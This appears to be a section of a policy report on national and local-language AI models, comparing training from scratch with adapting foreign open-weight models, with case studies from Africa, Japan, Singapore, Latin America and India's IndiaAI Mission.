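| Model | Developer | Parameters | African languages | Starting point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM (2024) | Lelapa AI | 0.4 billion | 5 | From scratch | *Lugha-Llama* |
| AfriqueLLM (January 2026) | McGill, Mila and partners | 4 to 14 billion | 20, later 50 | Llama, Gemma and Qwen models | Yu and colleagues |
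| Aura-2B | Not stated | 1.8 billion | 37 | From scratch | *Aura-2B* |
| MORENA (October 2026) | Vambo AI, South Africa | 1.5 billion | 12 | From scratch | allAfrica |

*Lugha-Llama* (2025) reports that InkubaLM averaged 32.9 percent across African languages on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, where guessing would score about 33 percent. In allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026), Vambo AI's co-founder Isheanesu Misi says that MORENA predicts African text better than a Google model eight times its size. Predicting text well is a different skill from answering questions, and the company advises users to train the model further for their own purposes. Misi also calls MORENA the largest open African model trained from scratch, although *Aura-2B* is slightly larger. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) adds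 an open text collection and model for South African languages.

Adapting a larger foreign model has worked much better. After continued pretraining on African text, code, mathematics and translations, Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B improved from 40.3 to 63.6 on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks ranging from translation to mathematics. It outscored Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has about twice as many parameters and scored 60.7.

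The same experiments show that text in one language helps little with another. A smaller model trained on 20 African languages did not improve in Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi or Wolof, which were not among the 20. When Yu and colleagues added text in 30 more languages, the average score for those five rose from 32.0 to 48.6, and scores for the first 20 languages did not fall. A project for a neglected language therefore can't wait for progress in larger neighbouring languages. It needs text in its own language, though a modest amount helps a lot.

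The best global models are probably still ahead of all of these. Azime and colleagues report AfroBench-Lite averages in African languages of 67.0 for GPT-4.1 and 66.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models scored about 80 in English. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Yu and colleagues, who used a different translation score and a wider set of languages. But both sets include Gemma 3 27B, which GPT-4.1 beat by 14 points and the adapted Qwen model beat by 3.

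GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and its successors have improved on it. *AfriSUD* (2026) tested how well models identify the grammatical links between words in nine African languages. Given one example, GPT-4o linked 46 percent of words correctly, GPT-5.2 57 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 70 percent.

Models that score well on tests can still be poor assistants. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) had models teach African languages to English speakers, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The AfriqueLLM models did worse than both the models they were built from and a Llama model with one billion parameters. The paper attributes this to the training data and the English-centred task. A simpler reason may be that the AfriqueLLM models lacked instruction tuning. The paper describes every model it tested as instruction-tuned, but Yu and colleagues did no instruction tuning and cite the lack of good example answers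 in African languages as an obstacle.

### Who owns the data

Much of this work depends on openly released data. CommonLingua's training data includes Wikipedia, broadcasts from Voice of America's African services and text from *WAXAL*, all of which its developers could use without asking permission. Yu and colleagues built on three public collections. If a language's speakers don't release their text publicly, both local and foreign developers will probably build worse models for it.

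The case for local control starts from the fact that communities now have to pay companies for access to what was built from their volunteers' donated work. Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen, in the *Proceedings of Resources for African Indigenous Languages (RAIL) 2026 @ LREC 2026* (2026), observe that commercial models were trained on collections such as MasakhaNER, but that people can reach the resulting knowledge only through the companies' paid interfaces. Their paper tests whether clever prompting can get usable Hausa and Fongbe text out of these models.

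CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, argues in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* that ordinary open licences cannot prevent this because they treat all users alike. The Nwulite Obodo licence (NOODL) instead sets different conditions for different groups of users, so that the people who supplied the data share in the benefit. Maseno University applied it to Dholuo data in 2025, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. *The Esethu Framework* (2025), from Lelapa AI and partners, offers another community licence with a similar aim and uses it for a collection of isiXhosa speech.

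These special licences make datasets harder to combine. Creative Commons terms already prevent anyone from publishing a dataset that mixes share-alike and non-commercial material, as van Gassen (2026) points out in *Open but Incompatible*, and every special licence adds another set of terms to reconcile. Keeping collections apart harms small languages most, because they have so few. The licences are also hard to enforce when large developers seldom say what they trained on. Tarkowski (2026), in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, agrees that open licensing has neglected imbalances of power, but treats NOODL as a promising but limited experiment.

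The choice between an open licence and keeping control of the data should depend on what the data is for. If the aim is for every model to handle isiZulu, a standard open licence is best. Control matters more for recordings of identifiable people, or for a collection good enough that a company would pay for it rather than do without. A team has to decide before it starts recording, because it can hardly go back to hundreds of speakers to ask for consent again.

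### What grassroots work adds, and who pays for it

A state project usually begins with the languages and institutions that the state recognises. *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo joined GSMA in a programme to extend Nigeria's approach to language models to other countries. Such a programme would take a long time to reach many languages. Azime and colleagues found national AI policies in only 12 of 54 African countries, and languages such as Luganda and Kikongo were not backed by any country with a policy. Hausa and Swahili are spoken in several countries, so no single government can represent all their speakers.

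Grassroots projects can start without a government's decision, and they can record people who disagree with the government. This matters more for a model's values than for its command of the language. Laws, textbooks and official news supplied by a ministry give a model the approved view of marriage or authority, while several hundred people talking freely about social norms, one of the subjects in the Malian recordings, will give it several views. African Next Voices is mostly used for speech recognition for now, so this effect on values remains a possibility. AfroBench-Lite does not test values, so its scores cannot show whether African-language models have different ones.

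Volunteers are also unrepresentative of society. Most of those who contributed to *CommonLID* were researchers, and the Malian recordings are not balanced between men and women, for reasons of custom and security.

Money from abroad pays for a large part of this work. The Gates Foundation supported African Next Voices, and Meta backed new recordings in 11 African languages. MLCommons, an American industry consortium, funded the report by Azime and colleagues, and Microsoft gave computing credits for AfriqueLLM. The study of NOODL also came from the Mozilla Foundation, with German support. Another programme, LINGUA Africa, chose 26 projects covering more than 50 languages and tied them to uses such as health, farming and justice (Whitehead, 2026, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*). Those priorities are sensible, but they would make it hard to get funding for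 a collection of proverbs, sermons or political argument.

Some African companies are trying to fund themselves from their own revenue. In September 2026, Lelapa AI was adding speech generation and preparing to expand beyond Africa (Whitehead, 2026, *Lelapa AI Adds Voice Generation and Looks Beyond Africa*). Vambo AI signed an agreement to train its models in the data centre of Cassava, an African company that works with NVIDIA (Mobile Europe, *Cassava announces another MoU*).

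If the funders left, the published data and models would remain, but no new languages would be added. Dependence on foreign models affects content more directly than dependence on funders does. GPT-4.1 wrote the translations for AfriqueLLM, the Bambara speech models were built from NVIDIA's English-trained ones, and the strongest African-language model described here is an Alibaba model trained further on African text. Volunteers can correct the labels and record the speech, but until someone can afford to train a large model from scratch, their work will go into a model that already has tendencies from its earlier training.

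## Adapting an existing open-weight model: Japan and Southeast Asia

AfriqueLLM got its best results by training an Alibaba model further on African text. Developers in Japan and Southeast Asia have used the same method since 2023, with much more local text and several generations of models to learn from. The best-documented projects are SEA-LION, from Singapore, and Swallow, a Japanese model family from the Institute of Science Tokyo and the national research institute AIST.

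### How continued pretraining works

Developers first choose a base model, and that choice still affects how the finished model performs. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) compared Japanese models built on different bases. Before any extra Japanese training, Meta's Llama 2 13B averaged 39.6 on eight Japanese tests and Alibaba's Qwen 14B averaged 44.3. After the training, the Llama-based Swallow averaged 46.3 and the Qwen-based Nekomata 51.5, so a gap of about five points remained. Teams have to choose without knowing much about a base model's training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes that Meta classed 8 percent of Llama 3.1's training text as multilingual but did not publish the share of each language.

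The second step is to decide whether to extend the tokeniser. Llama 2 has no token for 猫, the Japanese character for "cat", so it represents it as three bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. It also has no Japanese token longer than one character. The sentence 猫がいます ("There is a cat") takes at least seven tokens: three for 猫 and one each for が, い, ま and す. The English sentence takes four. With new tokens for 猫 and the polite ending ます, the Japanese sentence also needs only four.

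Fujii and colleagues added 11,176 frequent strings from Japanese text to Llama 2's 32,000 tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. For each new token, they started with the average of the vectors for the pieces the old tokeniser would have split it into. The larger vocabulary reduced the number of tokens in their Japanese text by 56 percent, so the same number of tokens covered 2.3 times as much text. They also trained versions without the new tokens, which scored 5 to 15 percent better on summarisation and about the same on other tasks. For Japanese, extending the tokeniser reduced the computation needed to train and run the model but did not make it more capable.

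That may not hold for scripts that a tokeniser handles even worse. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes models that kept NVIDIA's tokeniser, which cuts Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser did. The developers believe this limits what the models can learn from additional text, but they left a larger vocabulary for future work, so the effect is unmeasured.

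The third step is to mix other text in with the Japanese. Training on Japanese alone overwrites parameters that the model's other skills depend on, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Including some of the original training text reduces this. Fujii and colleagues could not get Llama 2's training text, so they used similar material. Their mix was 90 percent Japanese, 5 percent English web pages and 5 percent scientific papers. Swallow still lost some of its English knowledge. On a trivia test, the score fell from 62.7 to 48.4 for the 7-billion-parameter version, but only from 82.4 to 77.6 for the 70-billion version.

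Later projects replay much more. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran small trials and settled on a mix of 55 percent Southeast Asian languages, 25 percent English and 20 percent code. The Swallow Project's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) describes a model built on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Japanese web text made up nearly half of its 400 billion training tokens, and the rest included English, mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Recent base models reason far better than Llama 2 did, so there is more ability that further training could erase.

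The fourth step is to set the learning rate, which determines how far each batch of text moves the parameters. A high rate makes the model forget its earlier training faster, while a low rate limits how much it learns from the local text. Swallow's rate peaked at 0.0001 for the two smaller models and 0.00005 for the largest. Ng and colleagues used 0.00001. Both projects produced good models, so there is no standard value and each team has to find its own by trial. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training, but SEA-LION's developers skipped this for their newest models to keep them easier to change in the next stage.

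Finally, developers have to restore the model's ability to follow instructions, which continued pretraining weakens. Ng and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assistant, which scored 77 on a test of following English instructions. After continued pretraining and a first round of instruction tuning, the model scored 63. A second round raised this to 79. Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 generated 5 million of the 7.3 million examples in that round. The team also combined the parameters of several related models, a technique called merging, and twice blended Meta's original assistant back in. The final model, which is therefore partly Meta's assistant, scored 80.

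### What adaptation costs

A common approximation for training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. For a model with 70 billion parameters:

- 100 billion further tokens: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²² operations
- 15 trillion tokens from scratch: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

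Training from scratch takes 150 times as much compute because it uses 150 times as many tokens. Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), so the figure for training from scratch is realistic for a strong model of its time. The figure for adapting an existing model is close to the 5.0 × 10²² that Fujii and colleagues calculated for their largest Swallow model with a more detailed formula.

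Actual running times show a similar gap. The smaller of the newest SEA-LION models has the same NVIDIA architecture as Germany's Soofi S. Its continued pretraining took 114 hours on 32 processors, or about 3,700 processor-hours. Soofi S took 253,000 processor-hours on a newer chip.

Plans for training from scratch tend to be too optimistic. In *LatamGPT*, a set of slides on the Latin American model, Florez (2026) estimates that 128 NVIDIA H200 processors could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens in 39 days. Each processor would have to run at about twice its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Fujii and colleagues, who trained in 16-bit arithmetic, reached 43 to 51 percent of their processors' rated speed. At half the rated speed, Florez's run would take about five months, and training on 15 trillion tokens would take more than three years.

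### Japan's projects

Japanese teams both adapt existing models and train their own from scratch. AIST lists Swallow models built on Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. The Swallow Project released *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) on the same day as the GPT-OSS version, so it now maintains one model with a Chinese base and one with an American base. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, 2024) classes LLM-jp and Sarashina2 as trained from scratch. The National Institute of Informatics (NII), which develops LLM-jp, plans to release larger models by March 2027. NTT, the telecommunications company, also describes its tsuzumi 2 as trained from scratch.

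The Japanese government supports some of this work through GENIAC, a programme run by the economy ministry, METI, and the agency NEDO. GENIAC mainly pays for computing, according to the online retailer Rakuten (2025), which won a place in it. The programme's third round began in July 2025, according to METI's *GENIAC 3rd Cohort Kicks Off, Advancing Japan’s Generative AI Ecosystem* (2025).

Rakuten used the support for the largest of these models and the only one with a disputed origin. Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March as Japan's largest high-performance model, crediting "the best from the open-source community" without naming a base model. Coinlive reported that developers soon found "deepseek_v3" in the model's configuration file. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, the number of layers and the layer size also matched those of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model.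 KOCPC also reported that Rakuten had removed DeepSeek's licence and added a notice file after complaints.

| Project | Developer | Base | Latest version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow | Institute of Science Tokyo, AIST | Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, GPT-OSS | February 2026 | AIST |
| LLM-jp | National Institute of Informatics | From scratch | LLM-jp-4, April 2026 | NII |
| PLaMo | Preferred Networks | From scratch (13-billion model of 2023) | PLaMo 2.1, in tests of December 2025 | Fujii and colleagues |
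| Sarashina | SB Intuitions, part of SoftBank | From scratch (Sarashina2) | Sarashina2.2, in tests of June 2025 | Saito and colleagues |
| tsuzumi | NTT | From scratch | tsuzumi 2, October 2025 | NTT |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Rakuten | DeepSeek V3, not named at release | March 2026 | KOCPC |

A matching configuration file shows that two models share a design, but proving a common origin requires comparing their parameters. For example, LLM-jp's 8-billion-parameter model uses Llama 2's architecture but not its parameters. Rakuten's wording and the late notice make it very likely that its model is based on DeepSeek. KOCPC goes too far in calling the model a repackaged DeepSeek V3, since Rakuten may have trained it a good deal further.

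The omission matters because DeepSeek is subject to Chinese rules on what public AI services may generate. A Japanese ministry that did not know the model was built on DeepSeek's would have no reason to check its answers about Taiwan or the war. Rakuten (2025) reports that its model scored 8.88 on a Japanese conversation test, against 8.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only a comparison with DeepSeek V3 could show how much of that score came from Rakuten's work.

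### What Japanese text adds

To study whether local models are worth building, Saito and colleagues on the Swallow team gave 19 tests in Japanese and English to 35 models, including American models, adapted Japanese models and Japanese models trained from scratch. The team tested the models before instruction tuning, so differences in assistant training could not affect the results.

Models that did well in English on school subjects, arithmetic or programming also did well on the same tasks in Japanese, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. The three Japanese tests are translations of the English ones, which makes a strong correlation more likely. But on one set of encyclopedic questions testing knowledge of Japan, models that did better in English tended to score slightly lower.

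The team used principal component analysis to find a few underlying factors that account for most of the variation in scores. The first factor (65 percent of the variation) was associated with higher scores on nearly everything. It rose with the computation a developer had spent on English text (a correlation of 0.92). The second factor (15 percent) mainly reflected knowledge of Japan and translation from English into Japanese. It rose with the computation spent on Japanese text (0.78) but correlated only weakly with the computation spent on English text (0.16).

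The 35 models differ in many ways besides their training text, so correlations alone would not prove much. But the same factors appeared when Saito and colleagues left out every adapted model. Comparisons between adapted models and the exact models they came from also support the finding on knowledge. In tests by Fujii and colleagues, Japanese training raised Llama 2 7B's score on the encyclopedic questions from 34.1 to 59.7, and Llama 2 70B's from 52.6 to 69.6. Japanese arithmetic improved too, from 35.6 to 48.4 for the 70B model. Local text can therefore help a weak base model use its skills in Japanese, but a base that reasons better in English would bring the same gain.

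Newer results follow the same pattern. On questions about Japan, the smaller GPT-OSS Swallow model beat its base model by 13.0 points and the larger one by 11.4. The larger model lost 8.6 points on a set of hard science questions in English, and the team has not found out why. It scored 0.916 on a Japanese conversation test, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 0.897 but level with an Alibaba model that had no special Japanese training. Knowledge of Japan is still a strong reason to adapt a model to Japanese, but fluent conversation no longer is.

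Etiquette is partly a matter of language and partly one of culture. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested TinySwallow, a small Japanese model with an Alibaba architecture. The model changed its preferred level of politeness to suit the social situation in 93 percent of 56 cases. Braun wrote the cases alone. The study did not test Alibaba's original model, so TinySwallow may have inherited the skill from it.

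None of this work measures values. Saito and colleagues excluded safety and bias tests, which they thought belonged to later stages of training. They also warn that local models may reinforce prejudices specific to their society.

### SEA-LION's changes of base

AI Singapore trained only the first version of SEA-LION, a set of small models, from scratch. Since then, it has used a new base model almost every year. SEA-LION is part of a S$70 million national programme. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025) that it was not meant to compete with the leading global models.

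| Version | Base | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2023) | None | From scratch, 3 and 7 billion parameters |
| 2 | Llama 3 | Continued pretraining |
| 3 | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | 200 billion tokens |
| 4 (2025) | Gemma 3 | About 500 billion tokens in 11 languages |
| 4 (2025) | Qwen3 | About 100 billion tokens in 7 languages |
| 4.5 (May 2026) | Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 | Distillation from stronger models |
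| 4.8 (September 2026) | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 | 33.5 or 150 billion tokens, then distillation |

The figures for version 4 come from *OpenSeal* (2026), and those for version 4.5 from Montalan (2026), a member of the team. The Qwen-based version attracted the most attention. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists variants on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, and a version with an American base followed in 2026, so TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) overstated the switch to Qwen by presenting it as a change of sides. AI Singapore seems to take whichever open model suits it best at the time. William Tjhi, who leads the work, preferred Gemma 2 partly because its tokeniser handled the region's languages more efficiently, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more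 inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*.

In the newest version, adaptation brought large gains in languages that the base model handled badly. On SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own set of tests, the larger model averaged 63.4, compared with 49.3 for its NVIDIA base. Its Tamil score rose from 21.8 to 56.4 and its Burmese score from 5.0 to 31.4, while Indonesian, which the base already handled well, rose only from 70.8 to 73.1. Scores on cultural questions improved in all seven languages.

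The smaller model did less well, although it had received more than four times as much text as the larger model in continued pretraining. Its average rose from 46.9 to 51.6, but it scored below its base model on general knowledge in Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, and on cultural questions in Tamil and Thai. Training on more local text does not guarantee better local knowledge, particularly in a small model with a tokeniser that suits the language badly.

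### Latam-GPT and the price of local knowledge

Latin America's main project, Latam-GPT, shows how badly the exchange can turn out. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, launched it in February 2026. President Gabriel Boric said it made the region a "sovereign player" in the economy of the future, according to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026). The developers trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 297 billion more tokens, with material from 20 countries, according to a copy of the model card posted by the user StudioRose95.

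LatamGPT's weights came out on 1 June without any test results, so the language-model researcher vgaraujov tested them independently. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* compares the model with Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant and two newer ones, using only Spanish-language tests.

| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B assistant | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American culture, 104,847 questions (CHOCLO) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 |
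| Latin American culture, 500 questions (Trueque) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| Academic subjects | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 |
| School mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 |

Latam-GPT gained about two points on local culture and lost 16 on academic subjects. The gain on the larger set of culture questions is too large to be chance, but CENIA's project also wrote those questions, and they may favour topics in the model's training text. On the smaller set, Latam-GPT beat Llama by 13 questions out of 500, which could easily be chance, and a newer Google model with less than half as many parameters scored far higher.

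The loss is harder to explain. Forgetting is the most likely cause, especially as the model card mentions no replay of general English text or code, but the different instruction tuning of Meta's assistant and Latam-GPT could also have contributed. CENIA has not released the version from before instruction tuning, so nobody outside the project can tell which stage caused the loss. A new project can avoid this uncertainty by publishing both versions and testing each against the base model.

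### What foreign bases mean for a claim of distinctness

Tjhi has said that the world's models reflect the worldviews of the American West Coast and China. SEA-LION now builds on models from both places. Its Qwen-based version added 100 billion tokens of training to a base trained on 36 trillion, or about one new token for every 360 original ones. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* argues that a team that only adapts a model inherits the base's cultural biases along with its tokeniser.

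The small share of local text does not prove this. The last text a model is trained on affects it strongly, as the gains in knowledge of Japan show, and Swallow's developers also changed the tokeniser. A more serious problem is that the foreign influence continues after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-OSS generated many of the example answers used to train GPT-OSS Swallow. AI Singapore trained the newest SEA-LION models with an NVIDIA model that scored their answers token by token, then merged the results with NVIDIA's own assistants. Foreign models therefore had a large part in the training stages that most affect a model's advice.

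SEA-LION has been built on both American and Chinese bases, so it can be used to test whether a model's outlook comes mainly from its base. If it does, SEA-LION's outlook would have shifted between American and Chinese as the base changed. A researcher could put the same questions about family, religion and authority to the Qwen, Gemma and NVIDIA versions and to their three bases. If the SEA-LION models agreed with one another more than with their bases, the later training would have given them something in common, though the researcher would still need to rule out that they had learned it from the same foreign teacher model. The experiment would cost little because all of these models have public weights. Existing value tests of Swallow, LLM-jp and SEA-LION, and probes of the language in which Swallow works internally, are more direct evidence on this question than token counts.

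### Adapting or starting from scratch

Training from scratch takes so much more computation than adaptation that it needs a strong justification, and in 2023 it did not produce more capable Japanese models. Swallow 13B averaged 46.3 on Japanese tests, while PLaMo-13B and an LLM-jp model of the same size, both trained from scratch, averaged about 29. Even Llama 2, with no extra Japanese training, scored higher than those two. By the usual approximation, training PLaMo-13B took about 15 times as much computation as Swallow's further training.

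The difference has since narrowed. NII reports that LLM-jp-4 outscored GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on a Japanese conversation test, although GPT-4o was already two years old. An adapted model is also limited by the quality of its base. vgaraujov argues in *Local Knowledge at a Price* that no amount of regional text could bring a 2024 Llama model up to the level of 2026 models. The remedy is to change base models often, as SEA-LION does, so the local data stays useful longer than any one model.

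Training a model from scratch gives developers more control, because they choose the tokeniser, text and licence and can account for everything the model was trained on. Developers who adapt an existing model are limited to what its maker released. OpenAI did not release a version of GPT-OSS from before assistant training, so the Swallow team had to start with a finished assistant. Licence terms carry over too. According to the Swallow Project's *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* (2025), a Gemma-based Swallow model falls under both Google's and Meta's terms because a Llama model generated some of its training data.

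A model trained from scratch can still learn mostly from English text. PLaMo-13B was trained on 180 billion tokens of Japanese and 1.32 trillion of English, so its training data was 88 percent English, about the same share as Llama 2's. Adaptation is usually the better choice for a team that wants fluency and local knowledge. Training from scratch makes sense for a team that must know or control everything in the model. If that team also wants the model to have different values, it still has to find local text and local judges.

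## Commissioning models with public money: India

India's central government pays companies and universities to develop national models, mostly from scratch. Its programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (₹103.72 billion, or about $1.2 billion). The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, and in a reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, the ministry presented it as a step towards "sovereign AI capabilities". Besides models, the mission covers computing, datasets, applications, training, finance for start-ups and safety. Outlook Business reports that ₹1,500 crore, about 14 percent of the total, is set aside for building models.

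### What the state asked for

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) opened its call for proposals on 30 January 2025. According to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), the models had to learn from Indian datasets, "ensuring linguistic, cultural, and contextual relevance". This wording implies that cultural relevance follows from the data. The selection criteria covered the team, the technical approach, the timetable, proposed uses, ethics, scalability and finances. None covered testing whether the finished model knew more about India than a foreign one or gave Indians different advice. The ethics criterion came closest, but it dealt with data protection law and reducing bias.

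One official argued on cultural grounds that foreign models can give unsuitable answers because they are trained on Western data, according to StartupTalky's *MeitY Requests Ideas for Developing India's Own AI Foundation Paradigm*. A year later, the government's press office, PIB, explained the government's support for the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI mainly in terms of Indian languages, public services and self-reliance. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) also calls for AI "aligned with national priorities", a policy statement that gives little guidance on how a model should answer a question on marriage.

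The call attracted 506 proposals. IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission, says a panel of experts reviewed them in monthly batches, first come, first served. This gets money out quickly, but it favours teams that had a proposal ready and makes it harder to compare early applicants with later ones.

### Paying in processor-hours

Most of the support for Sarvam seems to have been computing power. The government invited suppliers to bid for each type of processor and let the other bidders match the lowest price. In January 2025, the lowest on-demand bid for the SXM version of NVIDIA's H100 was ₹170 an hour, against a listed market price of ₹480. The mission pays up to 40 percent of an approved user's bill. It was to cover the full bill for teams building foundation models, according to Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*.

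PIB values Sarvam's support at ₹246.72 crore, and the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science lists 4,096 H100s for the project. The lowest six-month bid for the SXM version that January was ₹139 an hour per chip. At that rate, running 4,096 of them for half a year would cost ₹249 crore, nearly the same as the support. That would be about 18 million processor-hours, roughly 70 times as many as the pretraining of Germany's Soofi S took on newer chips. Failed experiments and a second model could explain part of the difference, but a buyer should ask how the hours were used.

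ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million processor-hours for 237 projects by July 2026. That is about half of my estimate for Sarvam alone, so the total may leave out the largest allocations, or Sarvam may have used far less than I estimated.

In return, the state gets fairly little control. Under the terms of the call, reprinted by the Indian news site Janmabhumi, the developer keeps the intellectual property, the government receives a perpetual licence for public use, and payment depends on milestones. An official quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* said developers may also sell their models. The call also allows the government to take shares later. The Free Press Journal reported that the government was expected to take 1 to 2 percent of Sarvam in exchange for the computing. At the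 company's valuation of $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, compared with the support's cost of about $28 million.

The call did not require open weights. The Morning Context's *Should Sarvam AI open-source its models after getting government support?* describes the subsequent complaint that taxpayers should get no less than an open model, since DeepSeek had released one with private money. However, MeitY announced Sarvam's commission as an open-source model, and the company later released the weights.

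### Sarvam, from a Mistral base to its own

MeitY selected Sarvam in April 2025 to build a model with 120 billion parameters. A month later, the company released Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model built by further training a model from the French company Mistral. Critics objected that India's chosen developer was offering a tuned French model and pointed to Sarvam-M's few early downloads. The criticism was partly unfair, because Sarvam-M was not the commissioned model. But MeitY's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) listed Sarvam-M among the company's earlier launches without mentioning Mistral. The published call had not said whether an "indigenous" model could start from foreign parameters.

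In February 2026 Sarvam announced two models, with 30 and 105 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data that emphasised Indian languages. It published the weights in March under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. The larger model is 15 billion parameters smaller than commissioned, but this matters little because parameter count is a poor way to specify what a ministry needs. The model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes it much cheaper to run, and a good model with this design can outperform a bigger one.

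According to PIB, Sarvam's speech recognition handles all 22 scheduled languages, the ones listed in India's constitution, while its speech generator covers 11. Speakers of at least half the scheduled languages can therefore dictate a question in their own language but cannot hear the answer in it.

According to an opinion article in ThePrint, Sarvam's latest models reportedly beat Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT on India-specific tests. Gemini and ChatGPT each cover several models of very different strength, so a buyer would need to know which versions were tested. The Centre for Society and Policy found that evaluation of publicly funded models was not yet fully standardised, so the mission offers no common standard for settling such claims.

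Adoption is also hard to judge. Sarvam says its platform handles more than two million interactions a day, according to BasisPoint Insight's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam’s Round*, but that figure may include the speech and document systems it also sells. UIDAI, which issues India's Aadhaar identity numbers, has agreed to run Sarvam's technology on its own premises in ten languages. ThePrint argues that India's largest companies have not made comparable commitments.

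In November 2026 Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models on processors in India. It offers Sarvam's own models alongside Google's Gemma and the Chinese models DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM (Business Standard, *Explained*, 2026). Critics asked why a state-backed national developer was selling Chinese models. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that private money had paid for the processors and that Sarvam's subsidised allocation had ended in March. S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, found no misuse of the mission's support (webindia123, *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row*, 2026). The business seems legitimate to me, but traffic on the platform is no longer a measure of how many people choose an Indian model.

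### BharatGen, Krutrim and the other teams

BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, received the most money. Agarwal (2025), in *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*, reports that it was granted ₹989 crore, four times Sarvam's support. BharatGen plans to build models with up to a trillion parameters. Param-1, the model it had released by then, has 2.9 billion parameters and was trained mainly on English and Hindi.

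By July 2026 the mission had chosen 20 proposals, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones, and five of the models were public, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. The mission released two more in November, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). Soket AI showed its Eka-1 the day before the IANS report, about 17 months after MeitY announced Soket's selection.

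| Team | Commission or plan | State in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | 120 billion parameters, open source | 30 and 105 billion; weights public since March | MeitY |
| Soket AI | 120 billion, open source | Eka-1 shown 3 November; weights public | MeitY |
| Gnani.ai | 14 billion, voice | Speech-to-speech model on the minister's July list | MeitY; ANI |
| Gan AI | 70 billion, speech generation | Probably the Chariot-1 models of 26 November | MeitY; Prokerala |
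| BharatGen | 2 billion to 1 trillion | Multilingual models on the July list | Centre for Society and Policy; ANI |
| Avataar AI | Up to 70 billion, avatars | Video generation model on the July list | Centre for Society and Policy; ANI |

The Gan AI entry assumes that Chariot is Gan AI under a new name, which is an inference. Prokerala reports an official statement that Chariot was among the first four teams selected, but MeitY's original four were Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan. The first three were still using their own names in 2026, and Chariot-1 includes a speech generator, which Gan had promised. A public register of commissions would make this inference unnecessary.

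The other six teams on the Centre for Society and Policy's list of twelve have narrower aims. Tech Mahindra planned an 8-billion-parameter model focused on Hindi dialects, and Genloop planned 2-billion-parameter models for all 22 scheduled languages. Fractal, ZenteiQ, IntelliHealth and Shodh AI chose medicine, science or engineering, where distinct cultural values are hardly relevant.

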